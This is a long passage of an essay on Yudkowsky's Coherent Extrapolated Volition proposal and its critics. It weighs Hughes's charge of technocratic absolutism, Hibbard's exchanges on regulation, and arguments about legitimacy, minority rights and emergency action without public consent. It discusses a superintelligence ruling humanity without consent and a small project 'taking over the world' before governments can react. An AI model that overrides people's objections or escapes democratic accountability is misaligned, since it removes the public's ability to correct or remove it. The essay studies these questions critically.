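Hughes set CEV in a much longer history in his 2010 essay, subtitled "Liberal Democracy vs. Technocratic Absolutism". He began with John Stuart Mill's liberal argument in *On Liberty* that people who are left free generally pursue their own interests better than anyone else could for them. Hughes argued that the Enlightenment, the movement in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe that sought to reorganise society by reason, was divided over this view. Voltaire said he would rather obey one lion than 200 rats of his own species, and Spinoza thought that fear and superstition ruled the masses.

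If society needs rational reorganisation and most people are not rational, persuading a king is quicker than persuading the population. Several monarchs were willing to make reforms, including Frederick II of Prussia, who promoted religious tolerance, and Joseph II of Austria, who curbed the Catholic Church and abolished serfdom. Hughes traced the same reasoning through Napoleon's legal reforms, the claim that colonised peoples would benefit from a period of tutelage, and the dictatorships of the twentieth century. He did not think only the left reasoned this way. Even the founders of the United States feared "mobocracy", and he described their Senate as a landowners' body meant to check popular radicalism in the House.

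In Hughes's account, transhumanists inherited both sides of this quarrel. Most were firm civil libertarians. But in surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2005 and 2007, a third of respondents would not affirm that multi-party democracy with civil liberties is the best existing political system. Max More, the Extropian philosopher, hoped that people could improve on "monkey politics". The investor Peter Thiel looked for an escape from politics altogether. Hughes granted that libertarians like these had never advocated a despot, but he thought that despair about democracy and faith in elites and technology made despotism easier for others to defend.

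Hughes's main example was Yudkowsky, who had written in a 2008 paper that it was "vastly easier" to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through a global political change. CEV was the theory of rule that went with this strategy. According to Hughes, Yudkowsky and his followers were unconsciously echoing the Marxist-Leninist idea that the Party perfectly reflects the general will. In that doctrine, the masses suffer from "false consciousness", a mistaken view of their interests, and only the tutelage of a scientific dictatorship can reveal their true ones.

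Hughes, a democratic socialist, was using this comparison to accuse a group with libertarian roots of repeating the authoritarian left's worst mistake.

The political theorist Charles Rubin disputed Hughes's account of the Enlightenment in a reply on the website of The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism. He wrote that thinkers living under despots had to address their arguments to those in power, so their preference for enlightened despots over unenlightened ones does not show that liberalism favours despotism. Rulers who adopted liberal reforms also made their own positions harder to sustain. This criticism is fair, but it strengthens Hughes's worry about machines, because Joseph II's reforms could weaken his own monarchy, whereas Rubin thought a superintelligent despotism would be permanent by design.

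### The charge, premise by premise

Hughes did not set his comparison out formally, but it relies on four premises, which he thought CEV shared with Leninism:

1. What people say they want can differ from their real interests.
2. Some particular agency can discover those interests better than the people themselves can.
3. That agency may act on what it discovers without the people's consent.
4. If people object, this shows only that they have failed to understand their interests.

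Together these justify a government that its subjects can never correct, because every complaint confirms the diagnosis.

The first premise is harmless on its own. It is true of Fred and the diamond, and Hughes accepted it, since he hoped that better technology would help citizens "know and pursue their own interests". Yudkowsky clearly accepted the second premise for a machine that worked properly. He accepted the third where people's volitions cohere, though he had in mind something closer to emergency first aid for civilisation than a machine that decides everyone's future. Whether CEV deserves the comparison depends mostly on the fourth premise.

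Hughes's phrase about the Party also conflates two different ideas. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), distinguished the general will, which aims at the common good, from the sum of everyone's private wishes. In his view, a citizen who loses a vote has been mistaken about the general will, and the community may compel that citizen to obey it. CEV similarly presupposes that a people can have a will that counting their opinions would not reveal. But Rousseau required citizens to discover the general will by voting in person and denied that anyone could represent them, whereas CEV would replace their assembly with a prediction of what they would want.

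Lenin argued in 1902 that workers left to themselves would get no further than trade unionism, and that socialist theory had to reach them from outside, through a party of professional revolutionaries. In his account, the party already knew the workers' true interests. Yudkowsky's programmers would not know people's true interests in advance, or at least would not write their own opinions into the AI. If people's improved wishes favoured religious orthodoxy or free markets, the AI would have to follow them. Party leaders also gain personally from ruling, a motive that Anissimov had argued an AI could lack.

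Elected representatives raise a similar question in a milder form. They too sometimes act against their constituents' opinions, and tell themselves that the voters would agree if they had read the briefing papers. Unlike in the other cases, though, the voters can remove their representatives, even if the voters are wrong.

| Arrangement | Source of the standard | Who works out the answer | What an objector can do |
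|---|---|---|---|
| Rousseau's general will | The common good | Citizens voting in an assembly | Argue and vote, then obey |
| Vanguard party | Marxist theory | The party's leaders | Very little from outside the party |
| Elected representatives | Voters' choices | The representatives | Vote them out |
| CEV | People's own values, improved | A superintelligence | Object, and rely on the machine to weigh the objection |

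CEV most closely resembles the vanguard party in the kind of evidence it offers. A party can appeal to what workers will believe once they understand their position, and CEV can appeal to what people would want after they had grown up further. The people concerned can't check either claim now. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that CEV also assumes some way to reduce the opinions of multitudes to an approximate "we". Rousseau made a similar assumption, as does any democracy that speaks of the will of the people, but an election at least produces a count that the losers can inspect.

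*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a blog post that quotes the 2004 paper, doubts that there is anything a person "really" wants. A hunter who wants to kill a lot of animals might, in other circumstances, have become a vegetarian mathematician, and the post regards both sets of values as equally his. A commenter replied that the dynamic looks for what the wiser self thinks the earlier self should want, which can differ from what the wiser self wants for itself. A person can, for example, recommend a film without wishing to see it again. This reply answers some of the post's examples, but it helps less with the hunter, who may not want advice from a mathematician who finds hunting repugnant.

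Another point in the post suits Hughes's case better. A singleton would change the people whose wishes it claimed to follow. If they later agreed with it, the reason might be that it had predicted their wishes correctly, or that they had grown up in the world it made. A one-party state that runs the schools has the same trouble proving that its citizens really agree with it.

### What Hughes left out

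Hughes supported the fourth premise with one quotation, from the questions and answers that end the 2004 paper. One question asks what happens if someone disagrees with the CEV. Yudkowsky replied that the reader should imagine "the silliness of arguing with your own extrapolated volition", and he called such arguing dangerous and harmful too. Hughes stopped quoting partway through the next sentence. The few words he left out are, if anything, harsher, because in them Yudkowsky describes the objector as rationalising against a good answer.

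In the next paragraph, however, Yudkowsky says nearly the opposite. He considers a person who disagrees with the CEV of humanity as a whole, and lists several ways that person might be right. For example, the extrapolation might have gone wrong, or a different initial dynamic might have produced a different result. He writes that "A CEV has no moral authority" unless someone is foolish enough to take it for a god. He would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it, and he needs to make his own decisions so that someday he can "grow up and vote".

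Hughes was therefore wrong to attribute the fourth premise to him. A Leninist party expects a dissenting member to eventually agree, but a person who disagrees with a CEV may be correct. Hughes's essay depends on the comparison, so leaving out this difference is a serious omission. The difference concerns only what people may think, though, since the machine would keep acting whether or not they agreed.

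The same answer contains better evidence for Hughes than the line he used. Yudkowsky thought people needed a CEV that would "shut up and help", and guessed that it would hurt them if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning. He thought humanity should invent its own philosophies, and feared that people who could consult their extrapolated volitions would eventually do nothing else.

Rubin ended his reply to Hughes with a passage from Alexis de Tocqueville, who feared a mild, far-seeing power that would look after people's happiness and keep them in permanent childhood. Tocqueville contrasted this with a parent, whose authority prepares children for adulthood. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be like the parent. He hoped it would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", partly by leaving its decisions unexplained. But a power-holder that won't explain its decisions fails an ordinary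 test of accountability, even if its reason is kind. Yudkowsky did suggest that a good society would have background rules few and simple enough for everyone to learn, but people still wouldn't know why they had those rules.

### A citizen who still disagrees

Yudkowsky's paper sets a strict rule for dealings between human beings. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Humans are bad at predicting what others would want, and much too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. The Leninist party plainly breaks this rule. Yudkowsky exempted the machine, arguing that it would need different precautions.

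An invented case shows why that exemption matters. Suppose the outcome of a CEV is that nobody should grow old any more, a change Yudkowsky said he would like. Ruth has heard all the arguments and still believes that people should age and die. The machine predicts what she would think if she knew more and had longer to reflect. If she would still object, her objection counts in full, though the rest of humanity may outweigh it. If she would be glad of the change, her present objection counts for something, but the prediction may override it.

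Ruth cannot tell which of these happened, because in both cases she objected, ageing stopped, and the machine has not told her why. A defender can say that a decent CEV would let her go on ageing if she liked. It probably would, if most people value that sort of freedom, but she would also be depending on the machine to find out whether they do.

The exemption is also narrower than it seems. A superintelligence might have neither of the faults that make humans unfit to overrule Fred, but humans would build it and switch it on, and Fred might object to their doing so. Yudkowsky answered that if people's volitions opposed the whole scheme, the machine would find this out and stop. But the machine would then still be deciding what Fred wants, including whether he really objects to it doing so.

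Yudkowsky also replied that the arrangement would be temporary. He expected CEV to turn into direct voting as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Votes would then establish what they wanted, without any need for prediction. This is an attractive feature, and better defined than anything the vanguard party had. But colonial governments also promised self-rule to peoples who were ready for it, and reserved the right to decide when that was. Under CEV, the machine would decide. It might do so honestly, but a voter who thought she was already ready could not force it to hand over power.

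### The 80 per cent and the 20 per cent

A worse possibility is that the AI predicts everyone correctly and most of them are horrible. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20 per cent of humanity would turn out to care about kindness and fairness, however far the AI extrapolated. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since they themselves would not suffer. They might also rewrite the dynamic to exclude the 20 per cent, or to make them grow up selfish too. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

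If each wish counts in proportion to its strength, the 20 per cent prevail only when they care more than four times as much as the 80 per cent. They might well care that much about torture that the majority merely tolerates. But if the majority wants to exclude them as strongly as they want to be included, the majority wins. A procedure that ignored strength would be worse for them. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) considers AIs that choose whatever would beat each alternative in a one-on-one vote among billions of extrapolated people. An 80 per cent majority that voted together would win every such vote.

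A reader of an early draft asked why Yudkowsky did not include some inalienable rights. Yudkowsky replied that a right has to come from somebody's judgement. If the programmers put in rights that most of humanity would reject even after reflection, the programmers would be ruling humanity, which he regarded as a form of taking over the world. He also expected that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He guessed that humanity's own successor to CEV would include a bill of rights, and left it to the Last Judge to deal with the risk that it would not.

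He justified this by asking what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely did not want to spoil the future. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, but he could tell them to distrust their present opinions and include everyone in the extrapolation. He thought they would give him the same advice. He wrote that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else.

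The test is good at catching self-serving choices, but the argument against rights would also rule out a right that CEV already contains. Humanity did not vote to give everyone alive a place in the first extrapolation. Yudkowsky admitted that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, and that the programmers' starting point would have a large effect. If programmers may include everyone equally at the start, it is hard to see why making that inclusion permanent would be a seizure of power while letting 80 per cent abolish it would be fair. His best answer is caution, since a permanent mistake is worse than a temporary one, but exclusion could be permanent too.

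He later moved somewhat closer to the critics on outcomes but further from them on equality. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, considers the case where 90 per cent of people are "selfish bastards" and suggests a check. The AI first works out the CEV of everyone. It then works out the CEV of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and lets this second CEV accept or reject the first. If the first is rejected, the AI extrapolates humanity again without the parts that would use unchecked power with no concern for others. If the contributors' CEV rejects this result too, the system shuts down.

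The check is elegant in that people who think it acceptable to act without regard for others can hardly complain when somebody disregards that part of them. But it amends the old principle that programmers get no larger vote than anyone else. Contributors could not choose the outcome, but they alone could veto it, and in the text's example the project's funder is among the sponsors. This might remind a socialist of the early American Senate as Hughes described it.

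Equal weighting also has critics on the other side. A commenter on the same page pointed out that it would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so it is an odd way to avoid conflict with them. The commenter also noted that a rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence. Some classes within "humanity" would thus lose from equal weighting.

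Protecting minorities can also give a minority too much power. One method is to have people's extrapolated selves bargain, with a random person becoming dictator if the talks fail. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Cederborg with spotting a flaw in this method. Suppose 1 per cent of people would sincerely like to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Failed talks then carry a 1 per cent chance of hell, which is bad enough to cancel out a certainty of heaven. The others would concede almost anything to avoid that risk, so the 1 per cent could take the whole future. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who could miss this flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

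### Could a superior mind govern legitimately?

Even a CEV that dealt well with Ruth and the 20 per cent might have no right to rule. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what theories of legitimate government imply about a ruler far more intelligent than its subjects. Rost considers a more modest case than CEV, a machine that has a limited task and sincerely tries to do it. Human institutions can override or dissolve the machine, and they must renew its mandate periodically. Rost argues that it would still fall short of legitimacy, because these theories assume that rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways.

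The philosopher John Rawls held that political power must rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, and citizens cannot accept or reject reasons they cannot follow. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could understand even with full access. Only the second is a lasting obstacle. For Jürgen Habermas, legitimate law comes out of discussion among free and equal citizens, and the machine is not a citizen. David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's expertise that they should be the boss.

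Joseph Raz's account of authority offers the best defence of CEV. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have, even if they don't understand how it reaches its conclusions. The example of the two boxes fits this account, since Fred already had reason to choose the one with the diamond. But Fred can open the box to check, while people living under CEV would have no other world to compare with their own. Rost points out that people must be able to judge an authority's record, and that a far superior mind could change the conditions they compare and shape the measures they use.

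Rost's most useful observation is that checks can fail together. When a central bank is hard to understand, one check is weak, but others can hold because a legislature can still question the bank's governor and replace the people who run it. If the legislature could no longer judge the bank's performance at all, every check would weaken together, because each depends on that ability. The Last Judge would not restore these checks, because the programmers would appoint the judge, who would decide only once, before the machine had any record to examine.

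An obvious objection is that democratic theory was bound to give this result, since it requires the kind of understanding that the example rules out. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for real institutions such as courts and central banks, and accepts that some of the failures may show a gap in the theories. Two of the failures call for new theory in any case, to explain how to justify decisions to people who could never follow the reasoning and how people could contest a ruler permanently more capable than they are.

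The second problem comes from Philip Pettit's definition of freedom, which requires that nobody have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in one's life. A slave with a kind master is still unfree by this definition, and an AI implementing CEV would dominate everybody even if it were perfectly benevolent.

Yudkowsky's best reply to Hughes, that a CEV has no moral authority, makes the problem of legitimacy worse, because by his own account it would have enormous power and no right to obedience. He could answer that first aid does not need authority, which is true when the patient is unconscious, but a conscious patient can refuse. The remaining argument is that some such machine is necessary because everyone may die without it. That might justify building one, as an emergency can justify breaking into a house, but it would not make the machine a legitimate government.

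### CEV since 2004

Yudkowsky never treated CEV as settled. In the paper, he called it already obsolete and warned that he might scrap the idea in 2005. On Arbital, CEV remains an ideal but is considered too complicated for anybody's first superintelligent machine. That machine would instead carry out some limited task that removes the immediate danger, and people could agree in advance to try CEV next. In the 2023 note he went further, writing that CEV probably wasn't a good move for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt, even with a long time to think about it.

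His organisation has changed direction as well. MIRI (2025) describes its main work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe, and its work since then as raising the alarm about the race to build it. The website for Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares leaves the choice of whose values to follow for later. Its page *Aligned to whom?* (If Anyone Builds It) names CEV as one relatively fair proposal that would not encourage anyone to race, but adds that people could argue endlessly about its principles. Yudkowsky therefore no longer proposes CEV for the first superintelligence, which was the plan Hughes's essay attacked.

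The term is now also used more loosely, so that a single person can have a CEV. Habryka (2026) argued in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* that even a dictator who had everything he wanted, and unlimited time to reflect, would probably create a world full of flourishing people. Like the LessWrong essay defending concentrated power, the post argued that dictators do much of their harm to stay in power. Habryka still thought it important to represent people broadly, partly because nobody should hand the future to whoever races fastest. Commenters were less trusting, and one replied that some people enjoy tyranny for its own sake, that cruelty might survive any amount of reflection, and that Putin in control of a superintelligence would be worse than extinction.

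This use no longer counts everybody, which was what most clearly separated CEV from one-man rule. It may still be closer to what happens. In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a post from the following month, a commenter guessed that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy. The commenter also expected that controllable AI, if anyone achieves it, will follow instructions, and that human rivalry will probably result in someone fairly power-hungry giving those instructions.

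## Who may decide to build it

Under Yudkowsky's plan, a superintelligence would predict what all of humanity wants, but only after a few programmers and their donors had decided to build it. Being fair to everyone would not by itself give them the right to make that decision.

### A small project and four tests

Accountability has four parts, and a project can have some without the others. Authorisation means that the people a decision affects, or their chosen representatives, gave somebody permission to make it. Disclosure means that the affected people can find out what that person is doing. Answering for conduct means that an outsider can demand reasons and impose a penalty if they are bad. Removal means that the affected people can take the power away. A judge with a lifetime post has authorisation and publishes her reasons, but hardly anyone can remove her.

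In 2004 the Singularity Institute had no outside authorisation for its work. Its donors had agreed to the work, but they could authorise only the spending of their own money. A reader named Samantha Atkins asked why humanity should accept a solution from outside when it could improve itself. Yudkowsky replied that on this one occasion people could assign the moral responsibility to the Institute and its donors. He counted the result as humanity solving its own problems, since the programmers and donors were human and meant to solve them. The same reasoning would also count a military coup as a nation governing itself, since the officers belong to the nation and may mean to solve its problems.

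The Institute did much better on disclosure. Yudkowsky published his aims at length while he was still changing his mind about them, and considered describing his plans one of his responsibilities. He was less open about the design. The Institute meant to develop it privately, and Hibbard complained in 2005 that the Institute had published no details of its planned proof that the machine's main goal would never change. A defender could answer that publishing a working design would help careless people build the same machine without the safeguards.

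An American charity has to file public accounts, and state officials can act against it if it misuses its money. But nobody had the job of asking whether this charity should be trying to build a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky thought the programmers had a duty not to tinker with a running CEV to get the results they preferred, but he did allow them to stop it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Until the launch they could halt the work, vote among themselves to destroy the AI, or leave that decision to a Last Judge. This was a real restraint, but only the project's members and the judge they appointed could use it. Outsiders would have needed the police or a new law to stop the project, and they would have had to act before the launch, because afterwards no person would be in control for them to remove.

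### "There is nothing to fight over"

In his first critique, in May 2003, Hibbard attacked the Institute's reasons for keeping politics at a distance. He quoted Yudkowsky's earlier predictions that any AI regulations Congress adopted would be completely unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get Friendly AI right.

Yudkowsky answered within a day that "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knows how to give an AI any values at all also knows how to give it values that fairly represent humanity, while anyone who doesn't will get a machine that ignores their wishes and kills them along with everyone else. In his view, people who struggle over the AI's values are therefore only deciding "who gets to commit suicide". He feared accidents far more than greed. He also told Hibbard that he was not for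 sale at any price, and that he controlled only his own choices. Even if Hibbard believed all of this, he could still have objected that the public had no way to hold Yudkowsky to it.

Yudkowsky then rejected six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required: AI is a tool that amplifies its users' goals; its power depends on computing resources; the first AI will not race ahead of the rest; anyone can give an AI any morality; officials can inspect a design and tell whether it is safe; and the choices involve conflicts of interest worth voting on.

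Some items on the list have held up better than others. Hibbard correctly predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations rather than on researchers' desktops. So far several of these companies have kept close to one another in capability, so there is a great deal to fight over. But Yudkowsky was right that officials would not be able to read an AI's morality from its design. A modern system consists of hundreds of billions of numbers that its own makers cannot interpret, so regulators have trouble telling what they are regulating.

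Later that month Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of regulation, but proposed that any learning machine above a certain computing power should start with human happiness as its only value and learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that a machine could satisfy this rule with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard thought that no intelligent mind would make such a mistake, just as he himself would not consider replacing his wife with a doll and a tape recording.

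The mannequin example is a good objection to Hibbard's rule, because a well-meaning Parliament could have passed the rule and required everyone to build the wrong machine. It is a weaker objection to regulation in general because, unless the first mistake kills everyone, legislatures can amend bad laws.

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that democracy does not make anyone infallible. Hibbard thanked him for being honest and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute. Hibbard's argument was about consent, and he had never claimed that voters were infallible. He wrote that anyone who respects people enough to want them to be safe should also respect them enough to involve them in the decision. That argument would hold even if Congress were as ignorant as Yudkowsky thought.

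### Ten dollars to argue for 48 hours

Yudkowsky made the case against politics again in the CEV paper. People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, but he was much more worried about gifted, well-meaning young researchers at universities who had raised millions from investors. He thought they would destroy the world just as thoroughly, and would probably do so first. In his view, discussing the terrorists was an excuse to go back to shouting about politics, which feels like progress only because human minds evolved in tribes of about two hundred people.

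He compared people who argued over an AI's goals to revolutionaries who sit in cafés writing constitutions for a government they will never form. But he conceded that most successful revolutions still fail at the last step, which is being nice, and go on to wreak havoc. A socialist could reply that the people in the cafés were working on the part that usually goes wrong, even if they had started early.

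In the paper, Yudkowsky also announced, as an experiment, that only donors to the Institute could debate what CEV would decide or what kind of world it would create on SL4, the Singularity mailing list where he and Hibbard had argued. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of debate, $50 bought a month, $200 bought a year, and $1,000 bought the right to argue until the Singularity. Past donations counted towards the total.

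He said he wanted to keep speculation from replacing useful work, because he feared that people would enjoy it too much to do anything else. Technical discussion stayed free, and anyone was welcome to point out a problem. But he warned that he would notice if members slipped in speculation by adding "which could be a problem if" and would bill them for it.

The fee was a limited restriction. SL4 was a mailing list whose members could argue elsewhere for free, and Yudkowsky's joke about the bill suggests that he was not entirely serious. The paper also prints and answers a reader's worry about what the majority might do to a minority. Still, many political objections to CEV are predictions about what it would decide, and Yudkowsky would judge which of them identified a problem and which were only speculation. The fees also went to the organisation under discussion, so accountability depended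 a good deal on his fairness.

### Hibbard's reply to the plan

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (December 2005), Hibbard granted that CEV was clearer than the Institute's earlier guidelines but thought it still discounted politics. Yudkowsky had told people to ignore quarrels over AI design without saying what they should do instead. Hibbard concluded that they were supposed to give the Institute their money and time, and that the only path to safety on offer was for the Institute to finish first.

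He thought it hardly credible that the Institute would win, since its competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If it did win, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its members with prison if they continued or publicised their work. He based this prediction on a cryptography case, in which the government stepped in after George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977.

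The precedent only partly supports Hibbard's argument. He noted himself that a flood of publications on cryptography had followed and that the government had more or less given up trying to suppress them. But a method of encryption can spread in a journal article, while a building full of computers is much harder to hide from a government that wants it.

If humanity's wishes turned out not to cohere, CEV would fail safely, because the machine would not act. Yudkowsky took comfort in this, writing that the programmers could say no at any moment before the launch and leave humanity "no worse off than before". Hibbard's best point was to ask how that would stop other people from building a superintelligence by other methods. On Yudkowsky's own account, humanity was in mortal danger before the project began, so leaving it no worse off would leave it in mortal danger. Because the plan called for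 its supporters to avoid politics, it had no fallback if CEV failed.

Hibbard also expected politics to be difficult. He thought a campaign to stop everyone else from building AI would probably lose, because voters would enjoy the benefits of ever more intelligent machines. This admission is awkward for someone who wanted a public movement to take charge, and it makes the Institute's impatience easier to understand.

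Five months later, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments had time to react. If it did not, he asked, how could anyone but a government enforce the Institute's design on other builders? Yudkowsky would have disputed the phrase "take over the world", which he reserved for programmers who impose their own preferences. Hibbard was using it in the ordinary sense, which includes a takeover by people with good intentions.

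Hibbard kept to this view in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, a later exchange with Luke Muehlhauser of the Institute, where he said that the political problems of AI safety are harder than the technical ones. He worried more about a machine that accurately followed the values of the wealthy people who controlled it than about one that got human values wrong.

### A hundred million dollars or a movement

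Yudkowsky gave his fullest reason for avoiding mass politics in the 2008 paper that Hughes later quoted. He sorted plans for reducing great risks by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most people, voters or countries to cooperate. He regarded unanimous strategies, which fail if anybody defects, as practically impossible.

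He wrote that majoritarian strategies have worked, but that they take decades and that history books mostly record the movements that succeeded. Raising a hundred million dollars therefore looked much easier to him than changing world politics.

Yudkowsky's argument also depended on how AI would develop. If a single careless project could do only limited damage, a majoritarian strategy, in which most researchers build their machines safely, would be enough, and he could imagine laws requiring them to report how they planned to do so. He thought it more likely that the first superintelligence would settle everyone's future. One defector could then undo the others' work, and all that mattered would be who finished first. He thought people would probably still be able to switch to a majoritarian strategy if machines improved without sudden jumps.

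Hughes used the comparison as evidence that some transhumanists would rather win over elites than the public. He named Peter Thiel as the source of the hundred million and described the resulting machine as the last form of government humans would ever know. His quotation joins two passages and omits the words between them, where Yudkowsky conceded that the money is not easy to raise and that a global political change is not impossible. The paper therefore reads as less contemptuous of politics than Hughes's version.

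But Hughes was right that the argument leaves out who is entitled to act. It compares two courses of action only by their difficulty. Hiring a private army is also easier than winning over a continent, but that doesn't entitle anyone to do it. A local strategy in Yudkowsky's sense needs only a few people to carry it out, but its effects would reach everybody.

Yudkowsky has since come to favour political action. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argued that only an international ban, enforced everywhere, can stop a superintelligence that would kill everyone. In 2008 he had listed halting a technology among the strategies that require unanimous cooperation, which he considered impossible. He now argues that stopping one executive, researcher or company changes nothing because others would take their place, which is close to what Hibbard had told him in 2005. He also says he is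 somewhat amazed that politicians acted on his advice, and finds them more sensible than libertarian writing had led him to expect.

His change of mind shows that someone can understand the danger without seeing politics as a distraction, though it does not prove that his earlier strategy was wrong when he adopted it.

### What the surveys asked

Hughes thought that doubts about democracy went well beyond one institute, and cited the World Transhumanist Association's surveys of its members. In 2005 and 2007, the association asked them whether they considered multi-party democracy with civil liberties "the best of the existing political orders", even though people might invent better systems later. A third of those who replied did not say yes.

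The wording allows for something better to come along, so a futurist who hoped for that could still say yes. Support for democracy was also much lower than members' support for technology. In 2005, as Hughes reported in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (2007), 95 per cent affirmed a right to extend one's abilities with technology, and 94 per cent thought it wiser to be open to new technology than to ban it.

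The figure is weaker evidence of what the doubters wanted instead. "Unwilling to affirm" presumably covers people who were unsure as well as those who said no. It would include both an anarchist who thinks every state illegitimate and an admirer of Singapore. The members disagreed enough about politics that Hughes, in *Politics of the WTA*, had to deny that the association was a socialist organisation.

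More than 1,100 members answered the surveys of 2004 and 2005, and 45 per cent of them lived in the United States. They had joined a small movement and then chosen to fill in a form, so they were not a random sample, and no calculation corrects for that. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about three percentage points on a figure of one third. Reynolds (2008) observed in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a critical note on the association's third survey, that 90 per cent of the respondents were men. Nobody can tell whether transhumanism had anything to do with the result unless similar people outside the movement are asked the same question.

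The question did not mention AI either, so it cannot show that the doubters supported the Institute. A later survey shows that guessing their views would be risky. IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, by Hughes, reports that 58 per cent of radical leftists in the sample supported singularitarianism, compared with 45 per cent of everybody else. Hughes suggested that the idea of a sudden break leading to a new social order has long appealed to revolutionaries. The surveys support little beyond his modest claim that commitment to liberal democracy was far from universal among transhumanists.

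### When there is no time for a vote

Behind the Institute's impatience lay an argument from emergency. Yudkowsky never set it out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Careless people will probably build a superintelligence before long, and it will kill everyone.
2. A careful project that finishes first can prevent this.
3. This project is careful and able enough to do it.
4. Getting the public's permission would take longer than the time left.
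5. When there is no time to ask, people who can prevent a catastrophe may act without permission.

The opening premise was weaker in 2004 than it sounded. Yudkowsky wrote that the Earth was due to disappear on "an unknown deadline", but an unknown deadline is not necessarily a short one. The Earth has lasted more than twenty years since then, which left time for a good deal of politics. Nobody could have been sure of that beforehand, though, and people facing a possibly imminent danger don't wait to find out how much time they have. The danger also looks much closer now than it did then.

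The claim that a careful project could protect everyone by finishing first holds only if the first superintelligence gains a decisive lead. If several projects stay level, the careful one is just another competitor.

The argument most needs an outside opinion on whether the builders are careful and able enough, because careless people seldom think of themselves as careless. In 2004 Yudkowsky knew of at most one project with the necessary moral caution, and he evidently meant his own. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were also alarmed about AI, and they too decided that it would be better to build it themselves. Yudkowsky liked to ask what advice he would want his enemies to follow if they were building a superintelligence. If the advice is to go ahead without permission whenever you are confident of being the careful ones, everybody goes ahead, which creates the race that the careful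 project was meant to win.

Whether there is time to consult the public depends on how the risk of waiting compares with the risk of going ahead. Suppose careless builders have a 5 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe each year, and the careful project could either finish at once with a 30 per cent chance of a fatal mistake or spend five years under public scrutiny and reduce that chance to 10 per cent. Waiting carries a 23 per cent risk from the careless builders, plus the project's 10 per cent risk if everyone survives that long. The total is just over 30 per cent, practically the same as the risk of finishing at once.

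| Yearly risk from careless builders | Total risk if the project goes ahead now | Total risk if it waits five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 19% |
| 5% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 30% | 47% |

A small change in the yearly risk is enough to change the decision, and the people who estimate that risk are the ones who want to go ahead. Yudkowsky would probably also have disputed that scrutiny helps, given his opinion of Congress. If scrutiny did not make a mistake less likely, waiting could only add danger.

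People may act without permission in an emergency, but they are still accountable for what they do. A mayor may order an evacuation without first calling a council meeting, though she has to say what she is doing, explain it afterwards and face the voters at the next election. A project to build a superintelligence would need a much larger excuse, because Yudkowsky expected the programmers to make a last decision that set the machine irrevocably in motion. After that, nobody could act on any explanation they gave.

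In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), made a similar criticism of their own field. Their paper *Democratising Risk* argued that the field's most influential approach was "techno-utopian" and tied the study of extinction to a moral outlook that few people share, including transhumanism and a belief in the overriding importance of the far future. They also thought that the approach recommended dangerous remedies and that anyone who wanted exceptional powers could misuse it. They proposed separating the study of extinction from that outlook, bringing a wider range of people into the field and making its policy recommendations more democratic.

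Their criticism applies most strongly to people who count trillions of future lives, because the harm from almost any exceptional measure looks small next to such a total. It applies less to the simplest form of the emergency argument, which someone can accept just because they want their children to live, without any view about the far future.

All five premises assume that the choice of what to build is a technical matter. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) disputed this in *Unsocial Intelligence* by comparing definitions of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which already takes a position on what kind of work matters. They argued that if only large corporations promote such visions, whose values win becomes a question of "power divorced from legitimacy". Yudkowsky would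 reply that a machine that kills everyone serves no political side. That is a good reason to prevent such a machine, but it doesn't settle who should decide what to build instead.

### From an institute to companies

The small institute never built its machine. Companies with far more money took up the work, as Hibbard had expected, and the same four tests apply to them.

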